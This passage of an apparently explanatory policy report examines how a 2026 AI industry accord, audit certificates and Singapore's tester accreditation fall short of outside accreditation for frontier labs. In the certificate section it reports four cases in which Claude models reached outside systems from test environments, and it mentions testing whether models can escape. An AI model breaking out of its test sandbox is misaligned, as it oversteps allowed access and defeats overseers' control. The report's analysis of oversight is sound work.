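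The board committee is the closest thing the accord has to a deciding body. It could refuse to approve a release or demand a repair by a set date. But it is part of the company, and its members are supposed to look after the company's interests, so its decisions aren't accreditation by an outside body, though they may be good corporate governance. "Independent" directors are normally independent of management, but they can still lose money or their seats if a delay lets a competitor get ahead. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, most of the accrediting board members who hear a case come from outside the industry.

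### Progress on the accord

The companies set their first dates more than two months after signing. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the resulting timetable:

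- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance with the accord by the same January date.

The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor needs criteria before it can start an audit, so they could use January to get to know the company or help make the standards testable. But an auditor that helps write a company's controls shouldn't later certify that they work. The board committees may also meet too early to learn much, since a control introduced in late January will have almost no record to examine.

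The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The Forum has the technical contacts to develop such standards quickly. But it also represents companies that the auditors would assess, so outsiders should have a say in the criteria, or at least be able to read them. If the companies publish the standards but keep the auditors' reports secret, the public won't be able to tell whether developers met them.

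### Certificates that developers hold

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside certifier can refuse a developer's certificate, make it conditional on fixes, or withdraw it. This is closer in form to accreditation than anything in the accord.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, Desai's firm, had certified its AI management system. Amazon had announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several companies. The difference in scope matters because a certificate for a cloud service can be sound and still cover none of the company's work training its own models. Anyone who relies on a certificate should check whether its statement of scope includes training, internal use and the environments for dangerous tests.

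ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company judge its own controls, and even a wide scope doesn't make up for that. In 2026, after Anthropic had obtained its certificate, four cases came to light in which Claude models had reached outside systems from test environments. The certificate was therefore no guarantee of effective isolation. The cases don't prove that the certifier made a mistake, because a company can manage its AI as the standard requires and still have a weak barrier around a test.

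Newer certificates are designed to keep up with rapid change in AI. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a company that insures and certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter, which suits AI better than annual testing. But the offering covers agents that businesses use, so a developer with a certified agent could still have an uncertified and much more capable model in its laboratory.

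### Singapore's accreditation of testers

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme accredits firms that test AI. The AI Verify Foundation would examine a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and readiness to do the work, and check that it can deliver the services it advertises. The foundation planned to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. Applicants pay no fee for the 12-month accreditation, which removes one common reason for an accreditor to be lenient.

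The Foundation acknowledges that accreditation doesn't guarantee that an AI system is safe. A test covers a defined set of risks at one time. It doesn't cover later updates, emergent risks, differences in how a customer uses the system, or problems that arise when the system connects to third-party software. The organization that buys the test remains responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risks.

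Several of these exclusions matter a great deal for frontier developers. The leak through a contractor's server involves a connection to another company's system, and a new model is a large update. The programme also targets firms that test applications built on generative AI, such as tools for recruitment or healthcare. A firm could be excellent at this and have never tested whether a powerful model can escape. Singapore's scheme could help a developer find a competent tester for an application, but the accreditation would not cover how the developer runs its laboratory.

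### Adding an outside decision

Buyers could attach consequences to voluntary audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require frontier AI audits before buying AI services for high-stakes uses such as health and defence, and that they specify the assurance level, the risks covered and the auditor's accreditation. The buyer could then reject a developer, require it to fix a fault as a condition of purchase, or end the contract if a finding lapsed.

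Insurers could also make coverage depend on an audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. Once businesses know which losses they would bear themselves, they have a financial reason to prefer audited models.

Neither method reaches every developer. Some companies sell nothing to governments, and Safe Superintelligence, founded to build very capable AI, may not prioritize outside customers. A buyer may also care only about the product it uses. To cover a case like the Hugging Face breach, the contract would also have to depend on how the developer runs its internal models.

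The US government could try this with companies that signed the accord and sell to it. A contract could require the company to send the government its external auditor's report, fix serious faults by a set date, and let the auditor confirm the repairs before payments continue. The company could still refuse the contract, but if it signed, the auditor would also judge its response to the findings.
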